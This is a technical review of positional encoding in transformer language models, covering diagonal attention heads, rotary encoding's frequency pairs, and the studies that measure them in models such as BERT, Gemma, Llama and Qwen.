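Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, plotted the similarity between every pair of position vectors in several models. GPT-2's heatmap has a clear periodic pattern. In BERT's, nearby positions are similar, but there is no regular pattern at longer distances. BERT's heatmap also has a sharp break at position 128, because the model was trained on 128-token sequences for the first 90% of training, and only the last 10% included positions up to 512.

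Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measured how close such matrices come to being Toeplitz. They fitted a Toeplitz matrix to the dot products of all pairs of position vectors and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variance among the entries that the fit explains. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the offset determines every entry. Even an untrained table should score above zero, because random vectors of similar length have a uniformly bright main diagonal, which alone gives an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for 512 vectors with 128 dimensions and about 0.6 with 768.

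Their main comparison avoids this problem because the models have the same table size. ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT with 128-dimensional position vectors, and its second version trained for longer than its first. The $R^2$ rose with the extra training, and models with a higher $R^2$ tended to do better on language tasks, but longer training could have caused both the higher $R^2$ and the better performance. Wennberg and Henter also found diagonal structure in the other models they plotted, and RoBERTa and ELECTRA were much closer to Toeplitz than BERT. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, vectors 385 to 512 formed a block of uniform colour, as if training had hardly changed them.

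As with sinusoids, a Toeplitz similarity matrix doesn't guarantee Toeplitz logits. Wennberg and Henter checked this in the first layer of ALBERT by replacing every token's vector with the average token vector and computing the logits. For several heads, they plotted the logit against offset around five positions in the text, and the five curves nearly coincide. Some heads have a narrow peak at the previous or next token, some have a broad peak covering several tokens on either side, and others hardly respond to position. In this model, the trained weights preserve the dependence on offset, which the random matrices in Yan and colleagues' experiment destroyed.

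They also tested whether such curves could replace the position vectors. With position removed from its input, ALBERT judged whether one sentence follows from another with 78.8% accuracy. Adding a fitted curve of offset, made of up to five bell-shaped pieces, to each head raised accuracy to 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for the model with its usual position vectors. The curves recovered more than half of the loss, but the model had been pretrained with the position vectors.

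### Diagonal heads in BERT

Researchers noticed diagonals in BERT's attention maps before they knew much about its learned position vectors. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the base model, which has 144 heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) labelled about 400 attention maps by shape as vertical, diagonal, a mixture of these two, block-shaped or irregular, then trained an image classifier to label the rest. They thought only the irregular maps were likely to reflect grammar or meaning, and these made up between 32% and 61% of the total, depending on the task. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found that the heads that best survived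 pruning were no more likely than others to have irregular maps, and that many important heads had diagonal maps. A positional shape therefore doesn't indicate that a head is useless.

Narrow diagonals like these may help explain why BERT's position vectors contain faster waves than GPT-2's. A head puts twice as much attention on the previous token as on the current one when the previous token's logit is 0.69 higher. A wave that peaks at the previous token can produce this difference with an amplitude of about 2.4 if its period is 8 positions, but would need an amplitude of about 9,200 if its period were 512. GPT-2 can favour recent tokens by giving later positions higher scores, because its mask hides everything after the query. BERT has no such mask, so the same scores would send every query's attention to the end of the text.

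To test whether heads that seem to follow grammar are only following position, Clark and colleagues also compared each head with the best rule of the form "always choose the word $n$ places away." For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", the best head found the right word 70.4% of the time, and always choosing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. For adjectives the figures were 75.6% and 68.3%. Such heads may encode very little about grammar. But the best head for linking direct objects to their verbs was right 86.8% of the time, and no fixed offset did better than 40%.

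## How rotary encoding produces diagonal attention

With sinusoidal encodings, the positional part of the logits is Toeplitz only if training brings the query-key matrix close to a rotation-like form. Rotary encoding has that form by design because it rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head. In some heads of models that use it, nearly all the attention falls on a single diagonal.

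### Rotating queries and keys in pairs

A query with $d$ entries contains $d/2$ rotary pairs. Each pair is an arrow in a plane, with a length and an angle. At position $i$, the encoding turns the arrow of pair $k$ through the angle $\theta_k i$, where

$$\theta_k = b^{-2k/d}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, d/2-1$$

Rotary encoding turns the key's arrows in the same way, using the key's position $j$, and leaves the value vectors alone. The base $b$ was originally 10,000, as in the sinusoidal encoding. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000 and Qwen3 uses 1,000,000, so their slow pairs turn even more slowly.

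Take a single pair. Before rotation, the query's arrow has length $|q|$ and angle $u$, and the key's has length $|k|$ and angle $v$. After rotation, the angles are $u + \theta i$ and $v + \theta j$, and the lengths have not changed. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\theta(i-j) + u - v\big)$$

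The positions $i$ and $j$ remain only as a difference. With $A_k$ for the product of the two lengths in pair $k$ and $\varphi_k$ for the difference between the two original angles, the logit is

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_k A_k\cos\big(\theta_k(i-j)+\varphi_k\big)$$

Each term has the form $\alpha\cos\theta_k(i-j) + \beta\sin\theta_k(i-j)$, the same form that a rotation-like block produces with sinusoidal encodings. The rotation cannot produce terms in $i+j$ or terms that mix two frequencies.

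With rotary encoding, the logit for a given pair of unrotated query and key vectors depends on position only through their offset. The amplitudes $A_k$ and phases $\varphi_k$ come from those vectors, which depend on the tokens, so in general each cell of the logit map has its own amplitudes and phases and the map is not Toeplitz. But if the amplitudes and phases barely vary from token to token, all the cells follow nearly the same function of offset, and the logit map is nearly Toeplitz whatever the text. The attention map is then nearly Toeplitz too, apart from the fading that the causal mask causes in the first rows.

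### A previous-token head with three frequencies

Suppose a head has three pairs, with frequencies 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and amplitudes of 1. The head attends to the previous token if each key's arrow starts one step of rotation ahead of the query's, so that $\varphi_k = -\theta_k$. The query's extra position of rotation then aligns the two arrows. The sum becomes $\sum_k\cos(\theta_k(\Delta-1))$, where $\Delta$ is the offset, and reaches its maximum of 3 at offset 1. The last column of the table shows the attention weight relative to offset 1 when the logit is 10 times the sum.

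| Offset | $\theta=1$ | $\theta=0.1$ | $\theta=0.01$ | Sum | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 2.54 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 2.54 | 0.010 |
| 4 | −0.990 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.96 | under 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 2.78 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.998 | 2.52 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 2.79 | 0.127 |

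A query 20 positions into a text puts about 87% of its attention on the previous token and 10% on the token seven places back. The second stripe is false in the sense that the token's content does not cause it. It is the same side band as in the eight-dimensional sinusoidal example, and it appears because the fastest pair has almost completed a turn six positions beyond the peak. The tokens next to the peak get much less attention than the one seven places back because one radian of misalignment in the fastest pair is enough to suppress them.

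Adding frequencies weakens the false stripes. A fourth pair with frequency 0.5 turns through 3 radians over those six positions, nearly half a turn, so it contributes −0.99, which nearly cancels the fastest pair's 0.96. The sum at offset 7 falls to 1.79 out of a possible 4, and the stripe there disappears. The stripe at offset 64 remains, because 63 positions are almost exactly five turns at frequency 0.5. A fifth pair with frequency 0.05 removes it. An ordinary head with 128-dimensional queries has 64 pairs, so its false stripes are weak, as with sinusoids, unless only a few pairs have large amplitudes.

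The fastest pair produces nearly all the sharpness of the main stripe, accounting for 99% of the drop in the sum between offset 1 and its neighbours. With only the two slower pairs, the logit would have to be about 900 times the sum, instead of 10 times, to give the neighbours a relative weight of 0.01.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues proved that a rotary head can have its peak at any distance. For a given query and distance $r$, a key that produces this peak is the query with each of its arrows turned forward by $r$ steps. The logit is then largest only at offset $r$, because no whole number of steps at these frequencies makes an exact full turn. They also showed that, for texts up to a fixed length, a head can put as close to 100% of its attention as one likes on the current token or the previous one. Longer query and key vectors achieve this by multiplying all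 the logits, which widens the gap between the peak and everything else.

A single head without positional encoding cannot produce diagonal attention by itself. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text of three tokens, a start marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so the last query must give them equal weight. Each gets less than half, because the start marker also receives some weight. The proof applies to a single head whose inputs contain no position information, as in the first layer. In later layers, the inputs can contain information about order, because the causal mask lets earlier heads pass it on. Barbero and colleagues make no claim about what several heads can do together.

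In Gemma 7B, they found a head in the first layer that attends to the current token, another that attends to the previous one, and a second current-token head in the last layer. To see whether these heads resemble the construction in the proof, they compared each logit with the largest value that the lengths of the query and key allow, which a logit reaches only when the two vectors point the same way after rotation. For the first-layer current-token head, the logits on the main diagonal were between about 70% and 81% of this limit over six tokens. For the previous-token head, the logits at offset 1 were only 18% to 45% of the limit, so this head resembles the construction less closely. It still works because softmax depends on the differences between logits. Even for the token with the lowest offset-1 logit, the previous token's logit was 13.67 and the token's own was 3.08, so the previous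 token received about 40,000 times as much attention weight.

Barbero and colleagues don't know why the model has heads that attend only to the current token, but suggest that they might be a fault of training. Such a head passes each token's own information forward, which the residual connections around the attention layer already do. The use of previous-token heads is better understood. Cheng and colleagues describe how these heads copy information about each token's predecessor into that token. A later head can then find where the current token occurred before and retrieve what followed it. This pair of heads, known as an induction circuit, helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The first head's diagonal is positional, but the model depends on it to handle content.

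Position and content can also combine in one head. Another head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Its logits are about 7 for an apostrophe directly before the query, about 2 for the start marker, and between 0 and −12 for the rest. Its attention map looks like a previous-token diagonal with most of the cells missing. The amplitudes and phases in this head vary with the token, so its logit map is far from Toeplitz, even though the rotation works the same way as in the purely positional heads.

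### Whether attention decays with distance

Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encoding, argued for it partly because it makes attention decay with distance, and later work used the same argument to justify larger bases. Barbero and colleagues object that this argument assumes the queries and keys already point the same way. If every entry of both vectors is 1, all the phases are 0 and the logit is proportional to the sum of cosines from the sinusoidal encoding, which tends to fall with distance.

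They then drew the query and key entries at random from a normal distribution, and the decay vanished. The expected logit is 0 at every distance. This alone is weak evidence, since the expected value would also be 0 if the encoding shrank distant logits. But rotation does not change a vector's length, so the typical size of the logits also stays the same at every distance. They also repeated one random query and one random key along the whole sequence. Again there was no clear decay, which shows that constant vectors are not enough to produce decay and that the query and key must also be aligned.

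When the query and key are misaligned before rotation, their logit can rise with distance. In the three-frequency head, for example, the logit is higher at offset 1 than at offset 0. A bright band around the main diagonal of a rotary model's attention map therefore reflects the learned queries and keys, or related words tending to appear close together, rather than the rotation alone.

### Slash-dominant heads in three language models

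Cheng and colleagues looked for diagonal heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 500 long prompts from the LongBenchV2 benchmark, cut each to 6,000 tokens, and averaged every head's attention weight along each diagonal. They left out the first four positions because attention sinks there would distort the average. They call a head slash-dominant at an offset if its average weight there is at least 0.1, which is well over 50 times what uniform attention would give.

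The word "dominant" can mislead, because a head can qualify with up to 90% of its attention elsewhere. Some heads put all their attention on one line. In Gemma's first layer, the strongest head at offset 0 averages 1.000 and the strongest at offset 1 averages 0.904. These appear to be the two heads that Barbero and colleagues had found, numbered from 0 instead of 1. Another head in that layer qualifies at offsets 1 through 4, averaging 0.302, 0.197 and 0.101 at offsets 2, 3 and 4, so its attention forms a broad band. Offsets 0 and 1 are by far the most common. At offset 4, one head qualifies in Gemma, one in Llama and three in Qwen.

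To see whether the text mattered, they repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of random tokens. The table lists selected heads. Its last two columns show how much of the total squared length of each head's unrotated queries, or keys, lies along a single direction. A value of 1 would mean that all the head's queries, or all its keys, are multiples of one vector.

| Head (layer, number) | Offset | Real text | Random tokens | Queries | Keys |
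|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0, 4 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 26, 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.726 |
| Gemma 13, 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Llama 14, 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Llama 0, 0 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.956 | 0.860 |
| Qwen 21, 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
| Qwen 0, 6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |
| Qwen 6, 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

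Most of the diagonals survived, and many became stronger. Cheng and colleagues conclude that they are intrinsic to the model and do not depend on what the prompt means. The result supports this conclusion about the diagonals' existence but not about their strength. A head whose attention did not depend on content would score the same on both kinds of prompt, whereas Gemma's head 3 in layer 13 more than doubles its score on random tokens. Some words in real text probably draw part of its attention away from the diagonal. Cheng and colleagues also call the diagonals an effect of the architecture, which goes too far because the queries and keys that produce them come from trained weights.

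### Nearly constant queries and keys

Cheng and colleagues base their explanation mainly on the last two columns of the table. In each model, either the queries or the keys of slash-dominant heads averaged above 0.9 on this measure, and other heads scored lower. The vectors' lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean. If the queries and keys hardly change from token to token, the amplitudes and phases hardly change either, so the logits can depend only on offset.

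The vectors that enter these heads are far more varied than the queries. In Qwen's head 15 of layer 21, capturing 95% of the squared length takes 360 directions for the incoming vectors but only one for the queries. The query weight matrix itself has no single dominant direction, so the queries' uniformity must come from the weights picking out a component that nearly all the incoming vectors share.

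However, a bright diagonal in the attention map is not sufficient evidence that the underlying logit map is Toeplitz. A Toeplitz logit map requires both the queries and the keys to be nearly constant, and often only one of them is. In that same Qwen head, describing the keys takes 33 directions. If the queries are constant and the keys vary, each column of the logit map has its own amplitudes and phases. After softmax, the head can still produce a clean diagonal as long as the logit at the chosen offset is well above the others in each row, even if the logits along the diagonal differ greatly.

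Heads at offset 0 can also produce a diagonal in another way. Each query and key on the main diagonal come from the same token, so they can match each other even if they vary from token to token. This may be why Gemma's head 3 in layer 26 has a perfect diagonal although neither its queries nor its keys are close to constant.

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues traced the first layer's shared component to the token vectors, which lie roughly on a cone around a common axis. They projected every token in the vocabulary onto the direction that matters most for a head's queries or keys. The projections varied little from token to token, with a standard deviation of 4–8% of their mean in Gemma and 8–34% in Llama, compared with 953% and 1,312% for a random direction.

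Qwen2.5 differs from the other two models because it adds a trained bias vector to every query and key. Here the paper contradicts itself. One sentence states that the projected token vectors are much longer than the biases, and then concludes that the overly large biases cause the uniformity. The measurements settle the matter in favour of the conclusion. In all seven first-layer heads that the paper lists, the biases are longer:

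| Part of the vector | Length from the token (average) | Length of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 5.6 to 12.1 | 8.5 to 160.0 |
| Keys | 7.1 to 10.0 | 109.0 to 466.6 |

The sentence about the lengths is evidently a mistake. For keys, the bias is about 12 to 66 times as long as the part that comes from the token, which explains why the keys of Qwen's head 6 score 0.999 in the table of heads. For queries, the ratio is only about 1.3 in some heads, so the token's content still matters. Because the biases are the same for every token, the rotated query and key biases add a term to the logits that depends only on the offset. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this term without running the model.

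### Which pairs make the diagonal

To find out which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and turned off rotation for six pairs from one group at a time. An unrotated pair adds $A_k\cos\varphi_k$ to the sum at every offset. When the queries and keys are constant, this shifts every score in a row by the same amount, so it has no effect after softmax.

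In Qwen's head 15 of layer 21, the score at offset 1 fell from 0.699 to 0.114 without the six fast pairs, but only to 0.653 without six medium pairs and 0.693 without six slow pairs. In Llama's head 26 of layer 14, it fell from 0.516 to 0.077, 0.509 and 0.515 respectively. The calculation with three frequencies predicts this, since only fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions. The first pair in Llama's slow group takes about 34,500 positions to complete a turn, so it makes less than a fifth of a turn over a 6,000-token prompt.

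The paper's summary attributes the diagonal to both fast and medium frequencies. For most of the listed heads, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that the fast pairs are essential and the medium ones contribute a little. Some of the Gemma results also look odd. The score of head 13 in layer 19 drops from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever of the three frequency groups loses its rotation, which a difference between frequencies cannot explain.

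Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce such a head. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and learns to predict a number from examples in its input. They assume that all token vectors share a component and that the cosines of the fast pairs nearly cancel at every offset except 0. (The three-frequency head would fail the second condition because of its false stripe.) Under these assumptions, gradient descent turns the first layer into a previous-token head and the second into a head that finds the matching example. The setting is very simplified. Most of the weights are fixed in advance, the layers train one after the other, and the first layer's queries can respond only to the shared component, so much of the head's independence from content is built in.

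### Faint diagonals at long range

Llama and Qwen also have diagonals hundreds or thousands of positions away from the main one. To detect them, Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.001 and searched offsets from 500 to 5,000. They skipped offsets from 5 to 499 because related words in ordinary text are often that far apart, which would make a positional effect hard to isolate. Gemma had no heads above the lower threshold.

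These diagonals are very weak. The strongest one listed, in head 2 of layer 6 in Qwen at offset 2,294, averages 0.0075 on real text. The threshold is five times what uniform attention over 5,000 tokens would give. A line this weak shows up in a map averaged over hundreds of prompts but would be easy to miss on a single text. On random tokens, the Qwen head's score rises to 0.023, while the scores of the two first-layer heads listed for Llama fall by about half.

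The frequency test gives a different result for the long-range diagonal. Switching off the rotation of fast pairs weakened the diagonal in all 24 heads listed, but doing the same to medium pairs strengthened it in 15 of them, in one case from 0.0036 to 0.0103. The medium pairs therefore weaken the long-range diagonal in most of these heads, yet Cheng and colleagues attribute both the short-range and long-range diagonals to the same cooperation between fast and medium frequencies.

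### Repeated periods and false diagonals

*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation that fits the long-range results better. The study averaged the attention maps of Qwen3-8B over 100 book passages, each 4,096 tokens long. One first-layer head had its main stripe at offset 1, as a previous-token head should, but part of its attention fell on many parallel lines farther from the main diagonal, which the paper calls "ghost" sub-diagonals. These have the same cause as the false stripe at offset 7 in the example. Each pair repeats after a full turn, and at some distances enough pairs line up at once to resemble the intended offset.

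They proved that with constant queries and keys such repeats never stop. For any margin, however small, infinitely many offsets have logits that close to the maximum. The proof divides the possible combinations of angles into a finite number of cells. Since there are infinitely many positions, some cell must contain infinitely many of them, and moving from one of these positions to another changes every pair's angle by almost a whole number of turns. This doesn't contradict the result that a rotary head can attend to one offset arbitrarily sharply, because that result fixes the length of the text first. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when the repeats occur. Du and colleagues point out that the distances in this proof can be far longer than any real text when a head uses many pairs. The distances can be short when a head uses few pairs. In the three-frequency head, for example, all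 the arrows come almost back into line after 628 positions, and offset 629 gets 60% as much weight as offset 1.

The offsets that Cheng and colleagues list suggest that some of their long-range diagonals are repeats of this kind. Qwen's head 2 of layer 6 is also slash-dominant at offset 1, and its faint diagonals include offsets 1,038, 2,294 and 3,331. These lie 1,037, 2,293 and 3,330 positions beyond the main stripe. Over those distances the fastest pair makes 165.04, 364.94 and 529.99 turns, all close to whole numbers. The third distance is the sum of the other two, which fits this explanation because two shifts that each bring the arrows back into line should also do so when combined. On this reading, the medium pairs distinguish a repeat from the original, so switching off their rotation should strengthen the repeat. In this head, doing so nearly doubled the score at offset 2,294. The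 arithmetic makes it unlikely that each long-range diagonal has a separate function, though it doesn't prove that all of them are repeats.

To remove the repeats, Du and colleagues count a pair's contribution only when the two tokens are no farther apart than the distance over which that pair makes one full turn. In the three-frequency head, the fastest pair stops contributing after offset 6. The sum at offset 7 drops from 2.78 to 1.82, and its relative weight drops from 0.115 to less than 0.00001. In Qwen3-8B, the change erased the lines parallel to the previous-token stripe and left the stripe itself in place, without retraining.

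The model's average score on HELMET, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, also rose from 35.7 to 40.0 at lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Three other models improved by 0.5 to 1.2 points, but Llama3.1-8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. In further tests on Qwen3-8B, much shorter windows did serious damage, and windows longer than one turn brought no benefit. In that model, at least, the later turns seem to be mostly a distraction.

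A controlled experiment supports the idea that false diagonals take attention away from the real one. Du and colleagues trained small models on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000, so that only the four nearest tokens matter. They then doubled the length of the input, which makes room for more repeats. On the longer input, the ordinary model gave nearby tokens 76.7% as much attention as it had on the shorter one, and the restricted model gave them 82.8% as much. Repeats explain only part of the ordinary model's loss, since the restricted model also paid less attention to nearby tokens.

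## Frequency bands in the query and key weights of rotary models

The diagonals in a rotary model's attention maps come mainly from its fast pairs. In heatmaps of the queries and keys themselves, however, the brightest dimensions mostly belong to slow pairs and line up in bands across many heads and layers. Researchers disagree about what these bands do. A band's position is meaningful only because of rotary encoding, since the dimensions of a head have no fixed order in ordinary attention.

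### Why the dimensions keep their order

If a model doesn't rotate its queries and keys, as with sinusoidal encodings, multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and its $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves every logit unchanged. This can spread a single bright row of the head's query weights over all 128 rows.

Rotary encoding puts a rotation between the query and the key. Let $R_\Delta$ be the matrix that turns each pair through its frequency times the offset $\Delta$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the logit is $q_i^\top R_\Delta^\top k_j$, and the change of weights turns it into

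$$q_i^\top A^\top R_\Delta^\top A^{-\top} k_j$$

If queries and keys can point in any direction, the two expressions always agree only when $A R_\Delta = R_\Delta A$ at every offset $\Delta$.

To find the matrices that pass, cut $A$ into blocks of two rows and two columns, each linking one pair $b$ to another pair $a$, and treat the two entries of a pair as one complex number $z$. Any such block sends $z$ to $cz + r\bar z$ for some complex numbers $c$ and $r$. The first term rotates and scales, and the second also reflects. At offset 1, the condition becomes

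$$c\,(e^{\mathrm i\theta_b} - e^{\mathrm i\theta_a}) = 0, \qquad r\,(e^{-\mathrm i\theta_b} - e^{\mathrm i\theta_a}) = 0$$

All the frequencies lie between 0 and 1 radian per token, so the second bracket is never 0 and $r$ must be 0. The first bracket is 0 only if the two frequencies are equal, which happens only when the block links a pair to itself. So $A$ can only rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that, for almost all weights, these changes and renumbering the heads are the only changes to the query and key weights that leave the attention layer's output the same.

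*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that sharing keys between heads reduces the freedom further. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each set of keys, so a layer has 1,024 free numbers, compared with 524,288 for 32 unrotated heads with separate keys.

The argument requires the frequencies to differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that pairs with the same frequency can mix with each other. Dimensions that the model doesn't rotate all have frequency 0, so both brackets vanish for them and any invertible mixing is allowed. The small language model Phi-1 rotates only 32 of the 64 dimensions in each head, so the order of the other 32 is as arbitrary as in GPT-2.

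The remaining freedom to rotate and scale each pair affects how to read the plots. Rotating a pair can move brightness from one of its dimensions to the other. Scaling can make the pair brighter in the query heatmap and dimmer in the key heatmap. Neither changes the product of the pair's query and key lengths or moves brightness to a different frequency.

### One slow pair, two bands

How the bands look on the page depends on how the software stores the pairs. The interleaved layout puts the two dimensions of a pair next to each other. The half-split layout puts one in the first half of the head and the other in the same place in the second half. For a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, the positions are as follows, counting from 0:

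| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | Interleaved | Half-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 0, 1 | 0, 64 |
| 16 | 63 | 32, 33 | 16, 80 |
| 32 | 628 | 64, 65 | 32, 96 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 96, 97 | 48, 112 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 126, 127 | 63, 127 |

The slow pairs form one band at the edge of the plot in the interleaved layout, but two bands in the half-split layout, one at the edge and one in the middle. The middle band ends abruptly because the slowest dimension of the first half (63) is next to the fastest dimension of the second half (64).

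The half-split layout is more common. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) describes it as typical of Hugging Face's Transformers library. DeepSeek-V2-Lite interleaves its pairs instead, so Jonasson had to reorder its activations before comparing it with other models. In his plot of Phi-1, the half-split layout makes pair 12 appear as two bands of large values, 16 dimensions apart.

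To put half-split weights in order of frequency, take the rows of one head and alternate between its halves:

```
order = [r for k in range(64) for r in (k, k + 64)]
WQ_sorted = WQ_head[order]
WK_sorted = WK_head[order]
```

This assumes that each row of the matrix produces one dimension of the query or key. Plotting one number per pair is safer still. The square root of the sum of the squared entries in a pair's two rows doesn't change when the pair rotates, and multiplying the query's number by the key's also removes the effect of scaling.

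Experiments that remove dimensions also need to account for the layout. In the half-split layout, the 32 slowest-rotating dimensions are 48 to 63 and 112 to 127. Removing the last 32 dimensions instead would take only one dimension from each of the 32 slower pairs.

### Norms by frequency

Barbero and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of Gemma 7B by plotting the length of each of the 128 pairs in order of frequency. In every layer, the slow pairs had much longer queries and keys on average. The first and last layers also made some use of the fast pairs, through positional heads such as those that attend to the current or previous token. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, had no such pattern.

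The query bands were nearly the same for prompts in Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. Their location therefore depends on the model rather than on the particular input. The bands could still carry either position or content, because a dimension can respond to different words in each text and still be large in all of them.

Llama 3.1 8B has similar bands, although its base is 50 times larger than Gemma's. The bands begin at about 0.0003 radians per token in Llama, about five-eighths of the way through the pairs, and at about 0.0006 in Gemma, about four-fifths of the way through. Barbero and colleagues suggest that raising the base gives a model more pairs that rotate slowly enough to be useful.

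The weights show a related pattern. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, measured the importance of each query dimension by adding up the absolute values in its row of $W_Q$. They argue that rotation makes the fast dimensions of little use in long texts. When the distance to the relevant token can vary widely, the rotation between query and key in a fast pair of dimensions could be any angle, so the pair can't reliably signal a match.

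### Massive values

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison across models in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They computed the size of each query and key dimension over a whole input and called that value massive if it was more than five times the average for its head. In models with rotary encoding, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and two models that also process images, the massive values clustered in the same few dimensions across heads. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which don't use rotary encoding, had no such clusters.

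Jin and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding causes the concentration. Their closest comparison is between GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which they describe as differing only in the encoding. However, GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, several times as many as the largest GPT-Neo, so the comparison isn't controlled. The agreement across so many models is better evidence. The change-of-basis argument also makes it less surprising that separate heads have large values at the same index, which Jin and colleagues found counterintuitive. In a rotary model, that index has the same frequency in every head.

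They also note that the massive values form two mirrored clusters, one in each half of the head, and take this as a sign of rotary encoding's pairing of dimensions. The mirroring does confirm that the large values come in rotary pairs, but there are two clusters only because the half-split layout stores the members of each pair in opposite halves of the head. Their own formula pairs neighbouring dimensions, which would produce a single cluster.

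Jin and colleagues tested what the massive values do by replacing the largest entry of each query and key with an average value while the model processed its prompt.

| Task | Gemma2-9B, before and after | Llama3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3% → 15.1% | 76.9% → 4.0% |
| Finding a 12-character passkey in the prompt | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7% → 1.8% | 95.4% → 11.0% |
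| Facts about cities | 99.7% → 76.4% | 99.4% → 88.2% |

Replacing small entries had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues infer that models use massive values to understand the prompt but can recall knowledge stored in the weights without them. In another test, they added a false statement to the prompt, such as that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom. When asked whether New York was still in the United States, intact models did no better than chance. The altered models did better, apparently because they ignored the false statement.

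The film review results suggest less specific damage. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative would give 50%, so a score of 1.8% probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Llama's perplexity on these reviews also rose to about 80. The control is also poorly matched, because replacing a small entry alters a vector much less than replacing its largest one. The experiment shows that the large entries matter, but not that they hold meaning.

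### The apostrophe head

Jin et al. and Barbero et al. both think the slow pairs carry semantic content. Rotation changes these pairs least, so they can match a query with a key in nearly the same way at any distance. The best worked example is Gemma 7B's apostrophe head.

This head's fast pairs direct attention to an apostrophe directly before the query. When there is no apostrophe, one very slow pair, number 119 of 128, directs attention to the start marker. For every token except the start marker, the two query entries in this pair are about (−4.1, 11.3) and the two key entries about (11.2, −3.5). The start marker's key entries are about (−2.5, 1.3). An ordinary query's dot product in this pair is therefore −85.5 with an ordinary key and +24.9 with the start marker's key. The difference, divided by 16 (the square root of the head's 256 dimensions), is 6.9. If nothing else differed, the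 start marker would receive about 1,000 times as much attention as an ordinary token.

These numbers also show why the two halves of a half-split plot can look different. The pair's query is brighter in the second half and its key in the first, even though both belong to the same band.

This pair is semantic only in a weak sense. It uses a token's identity to distinguish the start marker from all other tokens, but it doesn't distinguish one ordinary word from another.

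### Rotary offset features

Jonasson attributes a positional function to the slow bands. He averages a head's queries and keys, then tracks how much each pair of dimensions contributes to the score as the distance $\Delta$ between query and key grows. The contribution is proportional to $\cos(\varphi - \theta\Delta)$, where $\varphi$ is the counterclockwise angle from the average query to the average key before rotation. (The paper prints a plus sign, but its bounds require a minus.) He calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution stays below its starting value at every distance up to the context length $L$. "Offset" in this term means a shift in the score, not the distance between tokens.

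Two bounds follow. The pair must not complete a turn within the context, or its contribution would return to the starting value, so $\theta < 2\pi/L$. The contribution must also fall at first, which requires $\varphi$ to be between $\pi$ and $2\pi$. It then reaches its lowest point when the angle has shrunk to $\pi$, and it returns to its starting value after a total rotation of $2\varphi - 2\pi$. For the context to end before that happens,

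$$\varphi > \pi + \frac{\theta L}{2}$$

Jonasson tested both bounds on three models. The table counts a pair as an outlier if its average key is longer than 9.

| Model | Context length | Pairs below the frequency bound | Outliers | Outliers below the frequency bound | Outliers that also meet the angle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 31% | 252 | 99% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 28% | 730 | 100% | 79% |
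| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 163,840 | 28% | 464 | 100% | 68% |

DeepSeek's 464 outliers are 29 distinct keys, each counted once for each of the 16 query heads that share it. In Phi-1, the longest vectors are much longer in pair 11, which makes a little over half a turn over the context, than in pair 10, which makes slightly more than one turn.

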